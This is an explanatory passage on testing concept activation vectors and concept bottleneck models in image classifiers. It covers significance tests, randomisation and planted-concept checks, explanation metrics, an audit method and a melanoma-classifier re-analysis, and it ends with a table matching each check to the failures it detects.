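A second test used a network trained to recognize blond hair from pictures where timestamps were common for blond people and rare for others. A white box often appeared with the timestamp. Using the original vector to remove the timestamp's direction from the activations helped slightly on pictures with timestamps but considerably lowered accuracy on clean ones. The adjusted vector worked well on both.

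However, making concept vectors perpendicular can make them less accurate. In the example with shifts (1, 0) and (1, 1), the Pattern-CAVs match the shifts exactly if the concepts are uncorrelated in the examples. The vectors in the perpendicular pair (0.92, −0.38) and (0.38, 0.92) are each 22.5 degrees off. The first reading still changes by 0.54 when b shifts the activations, so the vectors neither match the true shifts nor respond to only one concept each.

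The result also depends on which concepts the user includes, as with the dictionary in Interpretable Basis Decomposition. The method assumes that a layer has many more dimensions than there are concepts. *Probing the Probes* (2025) argues that fully optimizing CAVs to be perpendicular is probably impractical in such layers, because they have so many nearly perpendicular directions that the user would probably need to train many CAVs together to narrow down the choice.

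### Concepts tied to a position

TCAV gives every position in the activation grid its own entries in the concept vector, so a CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. This requires activations that contain information about position. Nicolson and colleagues call a layer's representation of a concept spatially dependent if some function φ recovers the concept's location μ from the activations of every image that contains it:

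φ(a) = μ

A concept vector v is spatially dependent if its reading is always higher when the concept is at one location, μ₁, than when it is at another, μ₂:

a(μ₁) · v > a(μ₂) · v

To see which positions matter to a CAV, the researchers reshaped it into the original grid and mapped the length of the part at each position, called the spatial norm. The average map over 30 CAVs was even when red objects could appear anywhere in the probe images. When the objects appeared only on the left, the norms were high there and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers could not move the objects in ImageNet images, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges of the probe images and found a similar effect.

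The average map can be even when the maps of individual CAVs are not. Individual vectors for "striped" had different maps depending on the random images, and these differences cancelled out in the average. A vector whose own map is even may still depend on position. If a vector has the entry 1 on the left and −1 on the right, both norms are 1, but the same stripe raises the reading on one side and lowers it on the other.

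Nicolson and colleagues report that almost none of the studies they reviewed had checked for these properties. They recommend checks rather than abandoning CAVs, and they try these checks out on a melanoma classifier (see "Sanity checks for concept attributions"). They also use spatial dependence to test whether a network is translation invariant, meaning that its response to a concept does not depend on where the concept appears. The test uses CAVs for the same concept at different locations.

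For this test they added classes to Elements that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". The CAVs for "stripes on the left" and "triangles on the left" had high TCAV scores for this class, while the scores for the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. The network was therefore not translation invariant for these concepts, which is what a class defined by position requires. They found similar but smaller differences in a vision transformer and describe the evidence as preliminary.

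A convolutional network can acquire information about position even though its filters are the same everywhere. The network usually pads the image's edges with zeros, so a filter receives different input near the edge than in the middle. *Probing the Probes* found that misleading responses in the upper corners persisted in a ResNet50 even with CAVs designed to be translation invariant, and attributed them to this padding.

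## Sanity checks for concept attributions

A concept classifier can be highly accurate even if its vector is impure, unstable or irrelevant to the prediction. Researchers have therefore proposed further checks, beginning with TCAV's significance test.

### Retraining with new random images

Kim and colleagues keep the concept images fixed and train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random images, to get a TCAV score from each run. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs can explain. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They count two hypotheses, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

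A large study needs a stricter correction. Testing 16 concepts on six classes at eight layers takes 768 tests. At a threshold of 0.025, about 19 of them would pass by chance even if no class depended on any concept. Dividing 0.05 by 768 lowers the threshold to about 0.00007.

The test detects a CAV whose direction depends mainly on which random images the user chose. It does not detect impurity, because the concept images are the same in every run. For example, the earlier "striped" vector also responded to close-ups. Training it against 500 sets of ordinary photographs would give nearly the same impure vector each time, so it would pass easily.

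Keeping the concept images fixed can let a meaningless concept pass the significance test. Suppose the concept is a random batch of photographs, the class score rises with a single activation, and the CAV points from the average of the random images to the average of the batch. Each run uses new random images and gives a TCAV score of 1 if the batch has the higher average activation and 0 if it has the lower one. If the batch's average happens to be one standard error above the true mean, it will exceed the average of an equally large random set in 84% of runs, which is highly significant. If the averages are normally distributed, the share of runs that score 1 is equally likely, across batches, to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, a share outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55 is significant, so about 90% of meaningless batches would pass.

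Whether a concept's average score is significant also depends on the number of runs, so significance doesn't measure how much the concept matters. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 is significant with 500 runs, but with 30 runs the average would have to reach about 0.59.

Pfau and colleagues found that even random vectors had non-zero sensitivity and that the t-test was not robust. They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the example images and computes a new vector each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose sensitivity is at least as large in magnitude as the real vector's. A meaningless batch of concept images passes this test only about as often as the threshold allows, because its labels are no different from shuffled ones. A vector that also captures something else the concept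 images share can still pass, because shuffling breaks that feature's link to the labels too.

### Why 0.5 stands for "no effect"

The value 0.5 comes from symmetry. Swapping the two random sets used to train a CAV reverses its direction, which changes the sign of every sensitivity. The TCAV scores before and after the swap add up to 1, so their average is 0.5.

Random vectors have an average score of 0.5 only if no sensitivities are exactly zero, because a zero counts as "not positive" for both a vector and its opposite. If 20% of a class's images have zero sensitivity, the average drops to 0.4. A concept with a score of 0.45 would then seem to count against the class when compared with 0.5, even though it scores higher than the average random vector.

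In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut, Noble and Gal avoid the problem by measuring the null value in each layer. They train random CAVs on pairs of random image sets and use the average TCAV score of these CAVs as the null, which is often very close to 0.5. They then compare the scores of 30 concept CAVs with those of the random CAVs, using Welch's t-test with a significance threshold of 0.01. This test allows the two groups to have different variances. Similar comparisons are common, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. But all 30 concept CAVs share the same concept images, so their agreement doesn't show how CAVs trained on another set of concept images would behave.

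A concept can have an influence even when its score is at the null value, because opposite effects can cancel, as in the earlier class of scenes where a and b agree.

### Randomised networks and shuffled labels

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the learning is undone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed two tests of this. The model randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer from the output downwards. The data randomisation test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network, which can memorise the labels but does no better than guessing on new images. In both tests, the explanations should differ from those of the network trained normally.

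Some saliency maps failed a test that uses a network trained on random labels. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant for such a network. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes the test as extremely time-consuming because training on random labels is slow and needs its own settings.

Applying these tests to TCAV takes some care because its score depends on two parts of the network. The layers up to the chosen one determine the CAV, and the later layers determine the gradient. Randomising only the later layers does not change the CAV or its classifier's accuracy. Randomising the earlier layers requires new CAVs, but these may still separate the examples well because even an untrained network preserves differences in colour and texture.

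A single randomised network can also produce a significant TCAV score. If only a linear layer with random weights follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same random vector for every image. Its dot product with a stable CAV then has the same sign for every image and every run, so the score is 1 for about half of such networks and 0 for the rest. A score of 1 at this layer of the trained network is therefore unremarkable. The angle between the gradient and the CAV is more informative, because two random directions in a layer with 2,048 activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude.

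Randomising a network's weights can be used to detect concept attributions that reflect the example images or the network's design instead of its training. This test doesn't detect entanglement, where one vector mixes concepts such as "red" and "triangle", because an entangled vector also changes when the weights change.

The test can mislead in other ways. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that randomising the top layers changes some activation statistics only mildly, so a good explanation may still somewhat resemble the original. A noisy explanation can score better simply because its noise differs each time.

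*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies similar tests to CBMs. It measures a trained label head's accuracy on the true concept values, then randomly reassigns those values to different concepts, so that the value for "striped" might be used as the value for "has hooves". If accuracy hardly falls, the head may be relying on how many concepts are present instead of which ones. Another version shuffles each concept's values among the images, which preserves how common the concept is but breaks its link to the other concepts and the label.

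The same paper trains several CBMs independently and swaps concept predictors between them. If a head does badly with another model's accurate predictor, it may have relied on extra information in its own model's concept values, which is a sign of leakage. The test would not detect leakage if both models leak in the same way.

Another check is to replace a concept bottleneck model's relevant concepts with irrelevant ones. If the model stays accurate, little of its accuracy depends on what the concepts mean. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this with terms from Roman law or random strings. In one of the four vision-language models it tested, both relevant and irrelevant concepts had high activations.

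### Planted concepts

A stronger check uses images in which researchers control the concept, so they know more about what the network should use. Kim and colleagues' captions were an early example. The Benchmarking Interpretability Method (BIM) (Yang and Kim, 2019) inserts objects into photographs of scenes. For example, one could paste dogs into bedrooms and other rooms, then train one network to name the object and another to name the room. A good attribution method should give "dog" more importance for the first network.

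Such a comparison catches methods that report every visible concept as important. But according to *Explaining Explainability*, BIM cannot show whether a network uses a concept for its predictions or how it represents correlated concepts, because the true relationships are hard to determine in real photographs. For example, a room classifier might learn to ignore pasted dogs, or it might respond to them because real dogs appear more often in some rooms.

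Nicolson and colleagues designed their artificial Elements images to answer both questions. Generating an image takes 0.004 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older collection of rendered shapes, so they could build many versions with different links between concepts. They argue that an accurate network must make every concept linearly separable before its last layer because each combination of concepts is a class, but this does not follow in general, as the earlier example of striped and unstriped animals shows. The measured accuracy of the concept classifiers is better evidence of separability, and they concentrated on CAVs that reached at least 90%.

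Tests that plant concepts in images reveal only the failures they were designed to detect. A method that finds a pasted dog may still fail on "irregular streaks" in a skin lesion, which are subtle and closely tied to other concepts.

### Flat and curved boundaries

A user can check whether a concept is linearly separable by training a linear and a non-linear classifier on the same activations and comparing them on new images. If the non-linear classifier does clearly better, that suggests the concept has a curved boundary, as Crabbé and van der Schaar argued in 2022. The comparison needs enough examples, because a linear classifier can also do badly by overfitting.

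Equal accuracy does not prove that there is a single direction, as the earlier example with digits and fingers shows. The comparison also leaves out the class score, so it cannot show whether the network uses the concept.

### Moving or removing the direction

To find out whether a direction affects the output, one can change the activations and run the rest of the network. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define two such changes. The first adds a tiny step along the concept vector v, as TCAV's derivative does. The second makes the smallest change to the activations a that brings the reading along v to zero:

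a′ = a − ((a · v) / (v · v)) v

For activations a = (2, 1) and concept vector v = (0.8, 0.6), the reading a · v is 2.2. Subtracting 2.2v from a gives new activations of (0.24, −0.32), whose reading is zero. A zero reading does not always mean that the concept is absent. If the concept classifier adds a constant of 1 to the reading, its output at a zero reading is 1, which is positive, so it still predicts the concept.

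Li and colleagues measured a concept's effect on a model as a change in the training loss, in the score of one class, or in the whole distribution of predictions. They tested these measures on language models, mainly the small Pythia-70M. The measures correlated moderately with one another, at about 0.5 on average, but only at 0 to 0.3 with measures of how easily people can understand a concept. If image classifiers behave similarly, a vector that produces a clear picture of its concept is weak evidence that the concept influences the output.

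Moving an image's activations along the concept vector and measuring the change in the class score shows whether a vector that separates the examples also affects the prediction. A fair test also moves the activations the same distance along random vectors, because any large enough change can disturb a network. Recording the effect for each image can reveal some interactions, since the same step may raise the class score in some images and lower it in others.

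The check does not detect entanglement. If the "striped" vector also responds to grass, removing it may change the prediction because of the grass rather than the stripes. The result is causal evidence about the vector, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Testing the concept requires changing the image, as Rahman and colleagues did with an image generator.

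### A second probe dataset

Repeating the analysis with another probe dataset, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, shows whether a concept vector depends on one particular collection of photographs. Also comparing results from two halves of the same dataset helps distinguish this dependence from unstable fitting.

Two datasets can still share an association. Buildings usually stand against the sky, so photographs from almost any source may produce a "building" vector that responds to sky. *Probing the Probes* looks for such associations among false positives, which are images that the classifier wrongly marks as containing the concept. The false positives for "building" suggested that sky was important, and those for "car" included roads and buildings. The paper also trains vectors on false positives and removes their directions from the original concept vectors, which made generated pictures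 of the concept clearer for most vectors.

Repeating the analysis with another fitting method is not always an independent check. In *Probing the Probes*, classifier CAVs and Pattern-CAVs were almost identical when trained on 10 examples but differed when trained on 50. Agreement between the two methods on a small dataset is therefore uninformative.

### Tests for neuron explanations

Researchers also need to check the measures they use to judge whether a label fits a vector. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 such measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They developed their tests for explanations of single neurons, but their definition of a unit covers any number computed from an image, including a reading along a CAV and an output of a CBM's concept layer.

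Their example is a neuron that responds only to pets. Among six pictures of animals, it responds to the two dogs and the cat. "Animal" scores as well as "pet" on the share of activating images that match the label, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on the share of matching images that activate the neuron. Only "pet" has a perfect score on intersection over union (IoU).

Oikarinen and colleagues generalize this with two tests. The missing labels test removes half of the correct concept labels at random, and the extra labels test adds wrong ones. A reliable measure's score should fall clearly in both tests. Only five of the 18 measures met this standard: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, IoU and the F1 score.

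This example shows why common measures of CAV quality can fail. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, and the concept classifier identifies exactly those 100. The table gives the classifier's scores with the correct labels, after removing the concept label from 50 of the 100 images, and after adding it to 100 images that don't contain the concept.

| Measure | Correct labels | Half removed | 100 added |
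|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| F1 score | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Researchers often test CAVs on equal numbers of images with and without the concept. Accuracy is more sensitive to wrong labels on these balanced sets, but it can misrepresent how the vector behaves on ordinary images. For example, if a CAV's classifier is right for 95% of the images in each group, but only 1% of ordinary images contain the concept, then only about 16% of the ordinary images it marks as containing the concept actually do.

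These tests check whether a CAV's reading matches its label. They never use the class score, so they do not apply to TCAV scores. Even a good measure can miss entanglement if the probe dataset does not separate the concepts. For example, if the red objects in the dataset are exactly the triangles, "red" and "triangle" have identical labels, so every measure rates them equally.

### The ConceptSMILE audit

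*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that needs no access to activations. The audit covers parts of an image with black, records how a model's concept scores change, and trains a second model, built from many decision trees, to predict these changes from which parts are covered. The training gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. The second model then shows which parts most affect each concept score.

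The audit was tested on 40 photographs of the retina, with 50 masked versions of each, and three concepts (lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc). The concept scores came from two models, neither of which used concept vectors: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered questions about the concepts.

The second model explained 85% of the variation in MedSAM's concept scores and 51% in Qwen's. These figures measure how predictable the scores are, and a score that always depended on the wrong part of the eye would be predictable too, so Mollapour and colleagues also checked whether the most important parts matched the labelled structures. For MedSAM, the area under the ROC curve was 0.59 to 0.91 for blood vessels, but for lesions it was 0.18 to 0.41, worse than guessing in all four image collections.

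Another test measured whether covering more of the relevant evidence changed the concept score more. For Qwen's blood-vessel scores, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 and was significant in all four collections. With the same weighting of images, MedSAM had significant correlations in only three of twelve combinations of concept and collection, two of them for lesions. The lesion results thus differ between the two tests, so a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on the other.

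Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a logo to the images and measured how much the explanations overlapped with those for the unaltered images, where 1 means complete overlap. For MedSAM's optic disc, the overlap was 0.96 to 0.98 with a date. With a logo, it was at least 0.91 in three collections but only 0.45 in the fourth. High overlap is desirable, but a concept score that did not depend on the image at all would also be perfectly stable.

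A user could test a concept activation vector (CAV) by removing parts of an image and recording how the projection of the model's activations onto the CAV changes. This would reveal a "striped" vector that responds to grass beside the animal. It would not detect entanglement between concepts in the same part of the image, such as an object's colour and shape, or show whether the class score depends on the projection.

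### The melanoma re-analysis

*Explaining Explainability* contains the fullest example of such checks in use. It re-analyses work by Yan and colleagues (2023), who used CAVs from a single layer to study a skin cancer classifier. Their approach assumes that each CAV represents its label, either a clinical sign, such as irregular streaks, or a possible confounder, such as a ruler in the picture.

Yan and colleagues' images are not public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar case. They trained a ResNet50 to recognize melanoma in the public ISIC 2019 collection, where it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. For the concepts, they used another collection, derm7pt, which experts had labelled for 12 clinical concepts, and added labels for dark corners, dark borders and rulers by hand. For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 CAVs, each with a different random selection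 of comparison images. They also computed TCAV scores, which Yan and colleagues had not used.

The choice of comparison images affected the accuracy of the classifiers for clinical concepts. They were only 50% to 65% accurate against random images, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% against images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. Accuracy for the confounders was 80% to 90%.

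The TCAV scores of many clinical concepts agreed across layers. Irregular or atypical signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, while the confounders were often not significant. But the scores were similar for both kinds of comparison images, including those that produced classifiers little better than guessing, so significance and agreement between layers did not show that the vectors represented the clinical signs.

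Nicolson and colleagues next compared the vectors with each other, expecting opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels), to have dissimilar vectors. When the comparison images lacked the sign, opposites were often the most similar pairs. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures and zero or negative cosines with all the others. The pattern disappeared with random comparison images. They suspect that opposites had similar vectors because they shared comparison images, and conclude that the vectors did not represent their labels.

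For example, suppose one activation records whether vascular structures are present and another records how regular they are. Regular structures lie at (1, 0.5), irregular ones at (1, −0.5) and images without any at (0, 0). The vectors from the last group to the other two have a cosine of 0.6 because both include the presence of vascular structures. If the comparison images instead average (0.8, 0), the vectors are (0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.5), with a cosine of −0.72. A user would be wrong to read either of the first two vectors as regularity alone, though their similarity need not be a fault in the network. Training a relative CAV on regular against irregular structures would remove the shared part.

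Nicolson and colleagues mapped which positions each confounder's vector relied on. In the earlier layers, the "dark corners" vector relied on the corners, as it should. The "dark borders" vector relied mainly on the top edge, so they retrained the confounders' vectors on randomly flipped images. The maps changed little, but accuracy improved and more layers gave significant scores.

Even then, the results for the confounders were weak. The network seemed sensitive to dark corners, but the scores varied widely. For rulers, the scores suggested a positive influence on melanoma predictions in layer 3.4 and a negative influence in layer 4.2, although the classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The paper's appendix excludes layer 4.2 from its ImageNet tests because only linear operations follow it, so each CAV's score there must be 0 or 1. If the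 same is true of the melanoma network, the ruler result in layer 4.2 is weak evidence.

The checks replaced an encouraging conclusion with a much more limited one. Nicolson and colleagues think neither set of clinical vectors can give meaningful TCAV scores, and they find only weak evidence about one confounder. Their findings do not show that Yan and colleagues' results were wrong, because the two studies used different images and networks and applied the vectors differently. They recommend that future studies report accuracy and significance, and also train CAVs in several layers, check whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and map the positions that each vector relies on.

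### Which check finds which failure

In the table, "partly" means a check reveals the failure only in some cases, and "if built in" means it does so only if the test images contain the failure. Leakage applies only to CBMs. The randomised-network check reveals none of the six failures because it tests only whether an attribution depends on training.

| Check | Interaction between factors | Noisy direction | Entanglement | Curved concept | Layer choice | Leakage |
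|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random images and t-test | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Shuffled concept labels | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Randomised network | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Planted concepts | If built in | Partly | If built in | If built in | Partly | If built in |
| Linear against non-linear classifier | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Moving or removing the direction | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
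| Second probe dataset | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| F1 score or IoU on ordinary images | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Covering parts of the image | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Several layers | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expected similarities between vectors | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Swapping CBM predictors and heads | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
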